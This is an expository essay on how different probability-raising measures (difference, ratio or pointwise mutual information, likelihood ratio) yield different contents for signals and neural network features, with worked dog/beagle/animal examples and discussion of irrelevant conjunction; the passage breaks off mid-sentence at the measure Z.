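# How the choice of probability-raising measure changes what a signal or neural network feature is said to represent

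## Information as probability raising

Natural information is the information that one event carries about another because of a real connection between them that doesn't depend on convention or intention. Smoke carries natural information about fire, tracks in the snow about a passing deer, and a monkey's alarm call about an eagle. Many philosophers now explain this connection in terms of probability, saying that a signal carries information about a state of the world when that state is more probable given the signal than it was before. But one signal raises the probability of many states at once, so identifying the state it is about requires a measure of how much it raises the probability of each. The measures in use can rank the same candidates differently. A similar problem arises in practice when researchers attach labels such as "dog" or "beagle" to parts of an artificial neural network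 that respond to some inputs and not to others.

### Dretske's condition

The modern discussion starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske and his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the central definition for a journal. Write F for the signal, C for the candidate content and k for what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that C when

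P(C|F, k) = 1 and P(C|k) < 1.

The first half requires the signal to leave no doubt about C, and the second requires that the receiver's knowledge alone did not already establish C. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of an empty tank, given the reading, is zero. The definition includes k, the receiver's existing knowledge, because the same signal can carry different information for different receivers. In Dretske's chess example, the news that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on a particular other square only for a receiver who knows that the remaining squares are occupied.

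Dretske gave three reasons for holding that a signal carries the information that a state obtains only if it makes the probability of that state 1. First, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could give each of two states a probability of 0.91 while the probability of both together was as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost through copying even if every link in the chain met the threshold. If a copy makes the original message 0.91 probable, and the message makes some event 0.91 probable, the probability of the event given the copy may still be below 0.9. Third, he argued that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that the ball is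 red, even though the probability of red is 0.94.

Very few real signals meet the condition. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's article, Suppes gave the example of particle counters. Physicists expect a counter to give some false alarms and to miss some particles, and it would be absurd to conclude that a counting experiment conveys no information. Suppes also replied to the first two of Dretske's reasons, saying that two fairly probable things may be less probable together as an ordinary fact about probability, and that people expect information to be lost gradually from copy to copy and plan for it.

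Dretske had foreseen the complaint and replied with the idea of channel conditions, the circumstances that everyone treats as fixed when judging how well one thing tracks another. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the meter, but an engineer who counted every such possibility as noise would have to say that no instrument ever conveys anything. Dretske therefore gives these possibilities probability zero. The reply works for springs and wires, but much less well for the case raised in *Information without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini 2010), in which children ring a doorbell and run away. Such pranks are part of the ordinary variation in what makes doorbells ring, and if a theorist may set their probability to zero too, almost any signal can count as carrying information. Only Dretske's third reason, the tie to knowledge, survives, and it matters only to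 those who want a theory of information to double as a theory of knowledge.

### From certainty to probability raising

The graded successor to Dretske's account drops his demand for certainty. Vervet monkeys give a distinct alarm call for eagles. Suppose, for illustration, that an eagle is close by in 2% of all minutes and in 60% of the minutes in which a vervet gives the eagle call. The call falls far short of Dretske's condition, since 40% of calls are false alarms. But it raises the probability of an eagle from 0.02 to 0.60, which gives a monkey that hears it good reason to run for cover. On the graded view, this increase is enough for the call to carry information about eagles.

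Scarantino and Piccinini require the content to be more probable when the signal is present than when it is absent, P(C|F) > P(C|¬F). Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, compares the probability given the signal with the probability on the background data alone, P(C|F) > P(C), and also counts a lowering of probability as (negative) information. The two baselines give the same answer about whether a signal raises a content's probability, because P(C) is a weighted average of P(C|F) and P(C|¬F) and so always lies between them. However, they give different values for the size of the increase.

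Any increase in probability is enough, however small, and the content need not be true on a given occasion. A false alarm still carries information about eagles, because eagles are more probable given a call of that type. But it does not carry the information that an eagle is there, a point on which Scarantino and Piccinini agree with Dretske.

Frequent co-occurrence, however, is not enough for a signal to carry information about a state. Stegmann makes this point in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* when discussing a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which also rests on probability raising. If a state holds on 70% of the occasions when the signal occurs and on 70% of the occasions when it does not, the signal makes no difference to the state's probability and carries no information about that state. Shea also requires that the correlation hold for some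 common underlying reason and not by accident, a condition that Scarantino and Piccinini leave out.

### How probable, and how much more probable

Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the logic of evidence, distinguished two quantities that relate evidence to a hypothesis. Firmness is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and increase in firmness is how much the evidence raises that probability. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, finds the distinction in the 1962 edition of Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Scarantino applies it to signals by treating the signal as the evidence and the candidate content as the hypothesis. Firmness is then the posterior, P(C|F), and increase in firmness is the increase from the base rate, P(C), to the posterior.

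A signal can greatly raise the probability of a state and still leave that state unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a positive test for a rare disease. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. A positive result then raises the probability of disease twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy. If the posterior alone determined the content of the result, a positive result would mean "healthy", even though it lowers the probability that the patient is healthy.

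When states start out equally probable, ranking them by their probability after a signal gives the same order as ranking them by how much the signal raised their probability, so the difference between the two measures is easy to overlook. Scarantino takes from Dretske an example with four states, each with a probability of 0.25, and a signal that changes these probabilities to 0.07, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.06. The second state is now the most probable, and its probability also rose the most. Candidate contents seldom have equal base rates, and are least likely to when one includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". Every dog is an animal, so no signal can make "dog" more probable than "animal".

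Scarantino points out that Dretske's condition conflated the increase in probability with the posterior probability, because it required both some increase and the highest possible posterior. The graded condition still requires an increase but sets no minimum for the posterior.

### Why the condition names no single content

Dretske accepted that a signal has more than one content. A signal that carries the information that a thing is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram. Under his strict condition, all of a signal's contents can be combined into one strongest content that implies the rest, because a signal that gives two states probability 1 also gives their conjunction probability 1.

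Under probability raising, by contrast, a signal can raise the probability of each of several contents without raising the probability that all of them are true. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection, the failure raises the probability of several viral diagnoses (another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but if those diagnoses exclude one another, they cannot all be correct. A signal can also raise the probability of a specific content while lowering the probability of a more general one. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show dogs, but very few show beagles. A signal that occurs with a few beagles and a great many cats can raise the probability of "beagle" while lowering the probability of "dog". Each candidate content therefore needs its own test, and a great many will pass because even the smallest rise counts.

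A signal can raise the probability of things that nobody would call its content. Stegmann (2015) remarks, in a note to the published version of the paper, that a honeybee's dance raises the probability that worker bees will soon leave for a certain place. Biologists say that the dance carries information about where the nectar is, but they do not count the workers' departure as part of its content. The eagle call likewise raises the probability that a large bird is present, that a predator of some kind is present, and that monkeys will dive into the bushes.

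A theorist can use something besides probability to narrow the list of candidates. Shea, for instance, appeals to a history of natural selection to get from mere information to the content of a representation. A theorist who uses only probabilities can either rank the candidates by how much the signal raises the probability of each and pick the top one, or report them all with the size of each increase, as Scarantino does and as the philosopher Brian Skyrms did before him. Both options require a measure of the increase, but the bare probability-raising condition only specifies whether there is one.

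### A network feature as a signal

On Dretske's account, nerve cells can carry information. The discharge of a photoreceptor in the eye, for example, carries the information that a photon has arrived. The same account extends to artificial neural networks. Such a network passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers. Each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the activations of the layer's units, or neurons. A list of *n* numbers specifies a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, so each image corresponds to a point in that space.

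A feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and its activation for an image is the projection of the image's point onto that direction. In a layer with only two neurons, an image might produce the activations (3, 1). For the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. For example, projecting onto (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation.

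The conditions above apply to events that either happen or do not, but activation comes in degrees. The researcher therefore sets a threshold, and the feature fires when its activation exceeds that threshold. If the threshold is 2, the feature fires on the image with activation 2.6. The signal F is the event that the feature fires. A candidate content C is a concept that may or may not apply to an image, such as "there is a dog in it". The probabilities are those for an image drawn at random from a given dataset, so they can be found by counting images. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images, with the following counts.

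| | Dog (C) | No dog (¬C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (F) | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Feature does not fire (¬F) | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four probabilities come straight from the table:

- The base rate, P(C), is the share of all images that show a dog: 100/1,000 = 0.10.
- The posterior, P(C|F), is the share of firings that fall on dogs: 80/125 = 0.64.
- The hit rate, P(F|C), is the share of dog images on which the feature fires: 80/100 = 0.80.
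- The false-alarm rate, P(F|¬C), is the share of the other images on which it fires: 45/900 = 0.05.

The posterior and the hit rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 80 dog images that made the feature fire. The posterior divides this by the 125 images of any kind that made the feature fire, while the hit rate divides it by all 100 dog images. Bayes' theorem calculates the posterior from the hit rate (0.80), the proportion of images that show dogs (0.10) and the rate at which the feature fires on other images (0.05). The result is (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.08/0.125, which is again 0.64.

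Dretske's condition would require the 45 in the top row to be zero, but it would place no limit on the 20 missed dogs, so a feature that fired on one dog picture and nothing else would satisfy it. The graded condition requires only that the probability of a dog when the feature fires (0.64) be higher than the overall probability of a dog (0.10). Comparing the hit rate with the feature's overall firing rate (0.80 against 0.125) or with its false-alarm rate (0.80 against 0.05) always gives the same result, because all three comparisons reduce to whether 80 × 855 is greater than 45 × 20, the products of the table's two diagonals.

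"Dog" meets the condition, but so do other concepts. Suppose the 1,000 images include 30 beagles, and the feature fires on all of them. They also include 400 animals, counting the dogs, and the feature fires on 115 of these. Each concept has its own two-by-two table, with the same 125 firings in the top row. Firing raises the probability of "beagle" from 0.03 to 0.24, "dog" from 0.10 to 0.64 and "animal" from 0.40 to 0.92. All three probabilities go up, but the bare condition doesn't determine which goes up most.

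## Three measures and an example on which they disagree

To name the content whose probability a signal raises most, a theorist has to put a number on each increase. Philosophers of science had already met this problem in confirmation theory, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and they proposed many measures. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, sets out nine. Three are enough to show the difficulty. With the signal F as the evidence and the candidate content C as the hypothesis, they are:

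- the difference measure, d = P(C|F) − P(C)
- the ratio measure, r = log[P(C|F)/P(C)]
- the likelihood-ratio measure, l = log[P(F|C)/P(F|¬C)]

In the dataset of 1,000 images described above, firing raised the probability of "dog" from 0.10 to 0.64, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. So d is 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54, r is log₂(0.64/0.10) = log₂ 6.4 ≈ 2.68 bits, and l is log₂(0.80/0.05) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Each bit stands for one doubling of the ratio.

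The formula for l seems to leave out the base rate and the posterior, but it can be rewritten in terms of them. The odds of C are P(C)/P(¬C), the probability that C is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Bayes' theorem gives P(C|F) = P(F|C)P(C)/P(F) and P(¬C|F) = P(F|¬C)P(¬C)/P(F). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(F) and leaves

P(C|F)/P(¬C|F) = [P(F|C)/P(F|¬C)] × [P(C)/P(¬C)].

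The likelihood ratio is therefore the factor by which firing multiplies the odds of C. In the same dataset, firing raises the odds of a dog from 100:900 to 80:45, a sixteenfold increase.

All three measures satisfy the relevance requirement: each is positive when the signal raises the probability of C, zero when it leaves that probability unchanged, and negative when it lowers it. (Without the logarithm, the neutral value of r and l is 1 instead of 0.) Brössel counts this requirement among the few things on which all Bayesian confirmation theorists agree. But it determines only the sign of a measure. Two measures are ordinally equivalent when they always rank cases in the same order, and Roche notes in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that no two of d, r and l are ordinally equivalent. Many arguments in confirmation theory tacitly depend on the choice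 of measure, a problem Fitelson (1999) calls measure sensitivity in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*.

### Pointwise mutual information is the ratio measure

Information theorists use a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI = log[P(C and F)/(P(C)P(F))].

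The measure r is log[P(C|F)/P(C)]. Since the posterior P(C|F) is defined as P(C and F)/P(F), r also equals log[P(C and F)/(P(C)P(F))]. This in turn equals log[P(F|C)/P(F)], the logarithm of the hit rate divided by the feature's overall firing rate. The factor by which F raises the probability of C is therefore also the factor by which C raises the probability of F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) presents this symmetry as equivalent to Bayes' theorem.

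The two names come from different literatures. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Crupi, Festa and Buttasi, 2010) traces the ratio measure to a 1921 book by John Maynard Keynes. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (Effenberger, 2013) covers PMI as a step towards mutual information, which is the average PMI over all combinations of outcomes. A philosopher who defends r and an engineer who scores labels by PMI have therefore made the same choice, and any argument for or against r applies to both.

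### One feature, three labels

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 inputs and a feature fires on 100 of them. Beagles appear in 20 inputs, dogs (including the beagles) in 100, and animals (including the dogs) in 1,000. The feature fires on all 20 beagle inputs, 80 of the dog inputs and 95 of the animal inputs.

| | Beagle | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that show it | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Firings that fall on it | 20 | 80 | 95 |
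| Base rate, P(C) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Posterior, P(C\|F) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hit rate, P(F\|C) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.095 |
| False-alarm rate, P(F\|¬C) | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.00056 |
| r, or PMI (bits) | **6.64** | 6.32 | 3.25 |
| Likelihood ratio (l before the logarithm) | 125 | **396** | 171 |
| d | 0.198 | 0.79 | **0.85** |

Bold marks the highest value for each measure. A researcher who labels the feature with the top-ranked concept will call it a beagle feature with r, a dog feature with l, and an animal feature with d. All three labels come from correct calculations on the same counts.

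The disagreement between r and d is easiest to see by counting firings. If firing were independent of what an input showed, the expected number out of 100 firings would be 0.2 on beagles, 1 on dogs and 10 on animals, in proportion to their base rates. The actual numbers are 20, 80 and 95. Dividing actual by expected gives 100, 80 and 9.5, whose logarithms are the values of r. Subtracting expected from actual gives 19.8, 79 and 85, and dividing those by the 100 firings gives d. "Beagle" has the highest ratio because its base rate is so low, but the smallest difference because only 20 of the firings are on beagles.

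For a single feature, r ranks the candidates by hit rate alone. Its second form is the logarithm of the hit rate divided by the firing rate, and the firing rate is 0.01 for every candidate. "Beagle" comes first because the feature fires on every beagle but only four in five dogs. How rare beagles are makes no further difference. Crupi and colleagues discuss this property as the "law of likelihood" and note that confirmation theorists take it to single out measures ordinally equivalent to r.

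The base rate does affect d, which equals P(C) × (the unlogged ratio − 1). So when two concepts have the same hit rate, the more common one gets the higher d. If the feature had fired on 16 of the 20 beagles, the hit rates for "beagle" and "dog" would both have been 0.80. In that case r would have been 6.32 bits for both, but d would have been 0.158 for "beagle" and 0.79 for "dog". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice between ratio and difference measures comes down to whether evidence supports a more probable hypothesis more strongly than a less probable one when both predict the evidence equally well.

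If firing and the presence of C are each scored 1 or 0, their covariance is P(C and F) − P(C)P(F), which is d multiplied by the firing rate. A feature's firing rate is the same for every label, so ranking labels by d gives the same order as ranking them by covariance with firing.

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which firing raises the probability that C is present, multiplied by the factor by which firing reduces the probability that C is absent. For "beagle", firing raises the probability of presence by a factor of 100 but reduces the probability of absence only from 0.998 to 0.80, a factor of about 1.25, so the product is about 125. For "dog", the factors are 80 and 4.95, because the probability that there is no dog falls from 0.99 to 0.20, and the product is 396. For "animal", the factors are 9.5 and 18, and the product is 171. "Dog" has the largest product because both of its factors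 are fairly large.

### When the measures can conflict

The three measures share two further properties, which Crupi and colleagues include in their definition of a measure of incremental confirmation. If two candidates have the same base rate, the one with the higher posterior gets the higher value. If they have the same posterior, the one with the lower base rate gets the higher value, except that l is infinite for any candidate the signal makes certain, whatever its base rate.

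So if one candidate has a higher posterior than another and a base rate that is no higher, all three measures rank it first. Suppose cats appear in 150 of the 10,000 inputs and account for 5 of the firings. "Dog" has a higher posterior than "cat" (0.80 against 0.05) and a lower base rate (0.01 against 0.015), so d, r and l all rank "dog" above "cat". The measures can conflict only when the candidate with the higher posterior also has the higher base rate.

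Nested concepts always meet that condition, apart from ties. Every beagle is a dog, so dogs must be at least as common as beagles, both in the whole dataset and among the inputs that make the feature fire. Concepts that are not nested can also meet it. If grass appears on 1,500 inputs and 60 of the firings, and collars appear on 50 inputs and 30 of the firings, d is higher for "grass" (0.45 against 0.295) and r is higher for "collar" (a ratio of 60 against 4). We have to check the counts to know whether unrelated concepts meet the condition, but we already know that a conflict is possible if a list includes both "dog" and "beagle".

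The three measures do not always disagree. If the feature had fired on only 10 of the 20 beagles, and still on 80 of the dogs, all three would have ranked "dog" above "beagle". This follows from the weak law of likelihood, under which a candidate with both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate gets the higher value. "Dog" would have had a hit rate of 0.80 against 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.002 against 0.009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the law a minimal form of Bayesianism that all parties can accept, and Brössel lists it beside the relevance requirement. The law gives no ranking in the original example, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall from "beagle" to "dog" and again from "dog" to "animal".

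The measures can also agree on the narrower label. A feature that fires only on the 20 beagles and one cat gives "beagle" and "dog" the same posterior, 20/21. Beagles have a lower base rate than dogs, so all three measures rank "beagle" first.

The choice between a narrow label and a broad one depends on how the feature responds to the inputs that only the broad label covers. Moving from "beagle" to "dog" adds 80 other dogs, and the feature fires on 60 of them. The hit rate for "dog" is the average of the rates for beagles (1.00) and other dogs (0.75), weighted by the number of dogs in each group. The broader label can therefore have the higher r only if the feature fires at a higher rate on the added inputs than on the original ones, and here the rate is lower.

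The test for d is much easier to pass. The broader label has the higher d whenever firing raises the probability of the added inputs at all, because the probabilities of non-overlapping classes add up. For example, d for "dog" is d for "beagle" plus d for "dog other than a beagle", or 0.198 + 0.592 = 0.79. Going from "dog" to "animal" adds 900 other animals. The feature fires on only 15 of them, but these other animals account for 15% of its 100 firings and only 9% of the dataset, so d rises by 0.06, which puts "animal" above "dog".

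So among nested concepts whose probability the signal raises, the top candidate under r is never broader than the top one under d or l. If the broader of two such concepts has the higher hit rate, it also has the lower false-alarm rate, and all three measures favour it.

Neither d nor l consistently favours broader labels than the other. In the example above, d favours the broader label, but in the earlier dataset of 1,000 images, l does. There, d is 0.21 for "beagle", 0.54 for "dog" and 0.52 for "animal", so "dog" comes first on d. The likelihood ratios are about 10, 16 and 17, so "animal" comes first on l. Firing slightly lowers the probability of an animal other than a dog, from 0.30 to 0.28, which is why "animal" scores lower than "dog" on d. But it also cuts the probability that there is no animal from 0.60 to 0.08, which is enough to put "animal" first on l. So l is not reliably intermediate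 between r and d in how specific a label it favours.

### Ranking signals for one content

So far the signal has stayed the same while the candidate contents varied. Researchers also fix the concept and ask which of several features best indicates it. The measures d, r and l always agree on the answer.

For a fixed content, such as "dog" with a base rate of 0.01, d is the posterior minus a constant, r is the logarithm of the posterior minus a constant, and l is the logarithm of the posterior odds minus a constant. Each increases with the posterior, so all three rank the features by posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this result for any two pieces of evidence and a single hypothesis.

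The feature in the table, A, gives "dog" a posterior of 0.80. A second feature, B, fires on 20 inputs, 18 of which show dogs, so it gives "dog" a posterior of 0.90. B has the higher d (0.89 against 0.79), the higher unlogged ratio (90 against 80) and the higher likelihood ratio (891 against 396).

The three measures therefore agree on which feature best indicates dogs, but the answer to what a given feature indicates can depend on the measure. Knowing that a feature is the best indicator of dogs also doesn't settle whether "dog" is the best label for it. Suppose all 18 of the dogs that make B fire are beagles. B is still a better indicator of dogs than A, but B's label is now "beagle" on all three measures, because "beagle" and "dog" have the same posterior given B and beagles are rarer than dogs.

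Not every measure that meets the relevance requirement agrees with d, r and l. Robert Nozick proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, and Crupi and colleagues point out that his measure can score one piece of evidence above another even when the other gives the hypothesis a higher posterior probability. That happens here. A scores about 0.80 and B about 0.18, because B misses 82 of the 100 dogs. Under d, r and l, the feature that "best indicates" a dog is the one whose firing makes a dog most probable. Someone who wants a feature that finds most of the dogs needs a different criterion.

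### Intuitions about the size of an increase

One might try to choose among the measures by asking which of two increases is clearly larger. Suppose one hypothesis goes from a probability of 0.09 to 0.9, and another from 0.00009 to 0.0009. Both become ten times as probable, so r is the same for both. The difference measure is 0.81 for the first and 0.00081 for the second, a thousand times smaller. The likelihood ratio is also larger for the first, at about 91 compared with about 10 for the second.

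A single feature can produce the same numbers. Suppose a dataset has a million inputs, of which 90,000 show dogs and 90 show otterhounds, a rare breed. A feature fires on 50,000 inputs, including half of the dogs and half of the otterhounds. PMI gives "dog" and "otterhound" the same score, although 90% of the firings fall on dogs and fewer than one in a thousand fall on otterhounds. "Dog" is surely the better description of what the feature responds to, so the tie counts against r.

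Crupi and colleagues trace the underlying dispute back to the 1620s, when some Florentine gentlemen asked Galileo about a horse worth 100 crowns that one person had valued at 10 crowns and another at 1,000. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini compared differences, as d does, and held that the higher estimate was further off because it missed by 900 crowns and the lower one by only 90. Galileo compared ratios, as r does, and held that the two were equally far off because each was wrong by a factor of ten.

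Modern philosophers have produced cases on both sides. Elliott Sober compared a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001. He thought the first was obviously the larger change in plausibility, yet the ratio is 9 for the first and 10 for the second. Roberto Festa replied with a rise from 0.000001 to 0.1 and one from 0.7 to 0.8. Here d ranks the second very slightly higher, but Festa thought the first was larger because it takes a hypothesis from a ridiculously small probability to a noticeable one.

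Roche discusses a similar case from George Schlesinger. An inspection reveals a flaw that raises an aircraft's probability of crashing on a flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Bad weather raises the probability that a soldier will die in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. By the difference measure, the second increase is slightly larger, which Schlesinger found absurd.

The likelihood ratio matches the reported intuition in Sober's, Festa's and Schlesinger's cases, but it conflicts with the intuition behind Schlesinger's case in an example from David Glass and Mark McCartney, whose argument Roche examines. In their example, the probability of one hypothesis rises from 2/3 to 76/77 and that of another rises from 1/10 to 19/25. The second increase is larger by that intuition, and also as a difference and as a ratio, yet the likelihood ratio is 38 for the first and 28.5 for the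 second.

| Increases compared | Larger by d | Larger by r | Larger by l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tenfold increases: 0.09 to 0.9, or 0.00009 to 0.0009 | First | Equal | First |
| Sober: 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.0001 to 0.001 | First | Second | First |
| Festa: 0.000001 to 0.1, or 0.7 to 0.8 | Second, barely | First | First |
| Schlesinger: one in a billion to 0.01, or 0.26 to 0.27 | Second, barely | First | First |
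| Glass and McCartney: 2/3 to 76/77, or 1/10 to 19/25 | Second | Second | First |

These intuitions are weak evidence about labels. Except in the otterhound example, they concern two unrelated hypotheses, often with different evidence for each, and people may be responding to something besides the size of the increase. For example, a crash that goes from unthinkable to a real danger calls for grounding the aircraft, while one more percentage point of risk may not change anyone's plans. Roche doubts that "increase in probability" has a single correct reading for the intuitions to track, since the distance between two probabilities can be absolute or relative, and either reading describes a real relation between evidence and hypothesis.

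## Why some measures favour contents that are too specific or too general

A feature with one clearly correct label gives a better test of the measures than intuitions about the size of an increase. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs show dogs, and a feature fires on exactly those 100, so its correct label is "dog". We can compare "dog" with a label that is too specific, covering only the half of the dog inputs whose file numbers happen to be even, and one that is too general, covering all the dog inputs and another 100 that show a lighthouse but no dog.

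| | Dog with an even file number | Dog | Dog or lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that show it | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Base rate, P(C) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Posterior, P(C\|F) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Hit rate, P(F\|C) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate, P(F\|¬C) | 0.0050 | 0 | 0 |
| r, or PMI (bits) | 6.64 | 6.64 | 5.64 |
| Likelihood ratio | 199 | infinite | infinite |
| d | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

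The measure r gives the half-sized label the same score as "dog", because r ranks the labels for a given feature by hit rate alone and both hit rates are 1. Even a label that fits one dog picture and nothing else gets the same score, because firing raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, also a hundredfold increase.

The likelihood ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can rate labels that are too general as highly as the right one. It is infinite whenever the false-alarm rate is zero. Here that rate is zero for every label that covers all the dogs, whatever else it covers, so "anything except this one picture of a cat" ties with "dog".

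Only d is highest for "dog", but it falls much more when the label is too narrow than when it is too broad. A label that covers only half the dogs has half the d, while one that covers all the dogs and an equal number of other items lowers d by only 0.01. In general, a label that covers all the Cs and is *k* times as common as C has d = 1 − *k*P(C), so extra breadth lowers d only slightly when C is rare. Doubling the label's coverage lowers d more than halving it does only if C makes up over a third of the dataset.

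This matters when the exact concept is missing from the list of candidates. If the only options were the half-sized label and one ten times too broad, a researcher using r would choose the half-sized label (6.64 bits against 3.32), while a researcher using d would choose the broad one (0.90 against 0.495). Tests of labelling metrics with missing or extra labels use the same comparison.

### Adding an irrelevant condition

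Most features are less tidy. The earlier feature, for example, fires on 80 of the 100 dogs and on 20 of the other 9,900 inputs. Suppose bicycles appear in 5% of inputs, regardless of whether there is a dog and whether the feature fires. Bicycles then appear in 500 inputs, including 5 of the 100 dog inputs, 5 of the 100 firings, and 4 of the 80 firings on dogs. Does the feature represent "dog" or "dog and bicycle"?

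Write X for the irrelevant condition. Because X is independent of C and F together, adding it multiplies the base rate and the posterior by the same factor:

P(C and X) = P(X)P(C) and P(C and X|F) = P(X)P(C|F).

The factor P(X) cancels from the ratio of posterior to base rate, so r stays at 6.32 bits. The difference between them is multiplied by P(X), so d falls from 0.79 for C to 0.0395 for "C and X".

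The likelihood ratio also falls, from 396 to 83, because the false-alarm rate is higher. The hit rate is still 0.80, since the feature fires on 4 of the 5 dogs with bicycles. But the inputs that do not show a dog with a bicycle now include 95 dogs without one, and the feature fires on 76 of them. Adding the 20 firings on inputs without dogs gives 96 firings on 9,995 inputs, or a false-alarm rate of 0.0096 instead of 0.0020.

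Irrelevant conditions cannot bring the likelihood ratio below 80, however many of them a label contains. The ratio is the product of two factors. Irrelevant conditions leave the first, the factor by which firing raises the probability of presence, at 80. They can only bring the second, the factor by which firing cuts the probability of absence, down towards 1. By contrast, d can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

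Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, require only that P(F|C and X) = P(F|C), which allows X to depend on C. Among the Cs, the signal must be as frequent with X as it is overall. In their example, C is the hypothesis that a coin is fair, X is the prediction that the second toss will land heads, and F is heads on the first toss. X may depend on whether the coin is fair, but if the coin is fair, X makes no difference to the probability of F. Under this weaker condition, Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that adding X to C leaves r unchanged, shrinks d by the factor P(X|C), and lowers l unless every C already has X.

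Ordinary concepts can contain an irrelevant condition in this sense. In the earlier variant where the feature fires on 16 of 20 beagles and 80 of 100 dogs, being a beagle makes no difference to whether the feature fires on a dog. "Beagle" is therefore "dog" with an irrelevant condition added, which is why r was the same for both. The difference measure d was a fifth as large for "beagle" as for "dog" because a fifth of the dogs are beagles.

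In practice, when two labels should tie under r, chance often puts the narrower one ahead. Suppose the 100 dogs belong to 20 breeds of five dogs each, and breed makes no difference to the feature. If 80 of the dogs set it off, we should expect about six breeds in which all five dogs do so by chance. Each of those breeds has a hit rate of 1, compared with 0.8 for "dog", so r ranks it above "dog".

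### Irrelevant conjunction in confirmation theory

Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It began as an objection to the hypothetico-deductive account, on which evidence confirms any hypothesis that logically implies it. If a hypothesis implies the evidence, so does its conjunction with any other claim. Brössel quotes Clark Glymour's example, in which the Stark effect, the splitting of spectral lines by an electric field, confirms the conjunction of quantum mechanics and the claim that the president of the Mormon Church is infallible. Carl Hempel held that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms all its consequences. If we add this principle to the hypothetico-deductive account, the Stark effect would also confirm the claim about the president on its own.

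Probability raising avoids this last result. Firing raises the probability of "dog and bicycle" from 0.0005 to 0.04 but leaves the probability of "bicycle" at 0.05. Firing still counts as evidence for the conjunction, though. The usual Bayesian reply, developed by John Earman, Roger Rosenkrantz and others, is that the evidence supports the conjunction less than it supports the original hypothesis. According to Brössel, this reply works with most of the measures he considers, including d and l, but fails with r.

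Hawthorne and Fitelson reject preferring one hypothesis to another just because it is more probable, since the evidence may have made that hypothesis less likely. For example, "healthy" may still be more probable than "ill" after a positive test for a rare disease, even though the test lowered its probability. Applied to labels, the same rule would always choose the broadest concept available. It would favour "dog" over "dog and bicycle" because "dog" is always at least as probable.

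Donald Gillies objected that r ignores logical strength. If two hypotheses both imply the evidence, r gives each the value log[1/P(F)], even if one rules out far more possibilities. In the labelling case, a concept "implies" firing when its hit rate is 1, so Gillies's objection applies to the tie between "dog" and "dog with an even file number" in the first table.

Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, defends the tie. He argues that adding an irrelevant conjunct should not change the degree of confirmation, precisely because it is irrelevant. He adds that any theory about past events includes an irrelevant conjunct, that the past really was as it now appears to have been. If irrelevant conjuncts reduce confirmation, the degree to which present evidence confirms a historical claim will depend heavily on how strongly someone already believes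 in the reality of the past.

This is a good reason not to treat every fall in d as a fall in the quality of the evidence. But it does not help someone choose a label. If "dog" and "dog and bicycle" tie, r provides no reason to leave the bicycle out. The worry about subjective belief is also weaker here, because P(X|C) is the proportion of dog inputs that include a bicycle.

Maher (2004) raises a different objection in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, that showing the conjunction to be less well confirmed only reduces the conflict with intuition, because many people think the evidence does not confirm the conjunction at all. This is less of a problem for labelling, because a great many concepts meet the bare probability-raising condition anyway, and the researcher needs a ranking that puts "dog" above "dog and bicycle".

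### The measure Z and irrelevant alternatives

A label can also become too general when someone adds an irrelevant alternative, as in "dog or bicycle". The clearest case of a measure that ignores such additions is one proposed by Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*. They took seven existing measures and divided each by the value it would have if the evidence made the hypothesis certain. All seven turned into the same measure, which they called Z. When the signal raises the probability of C,

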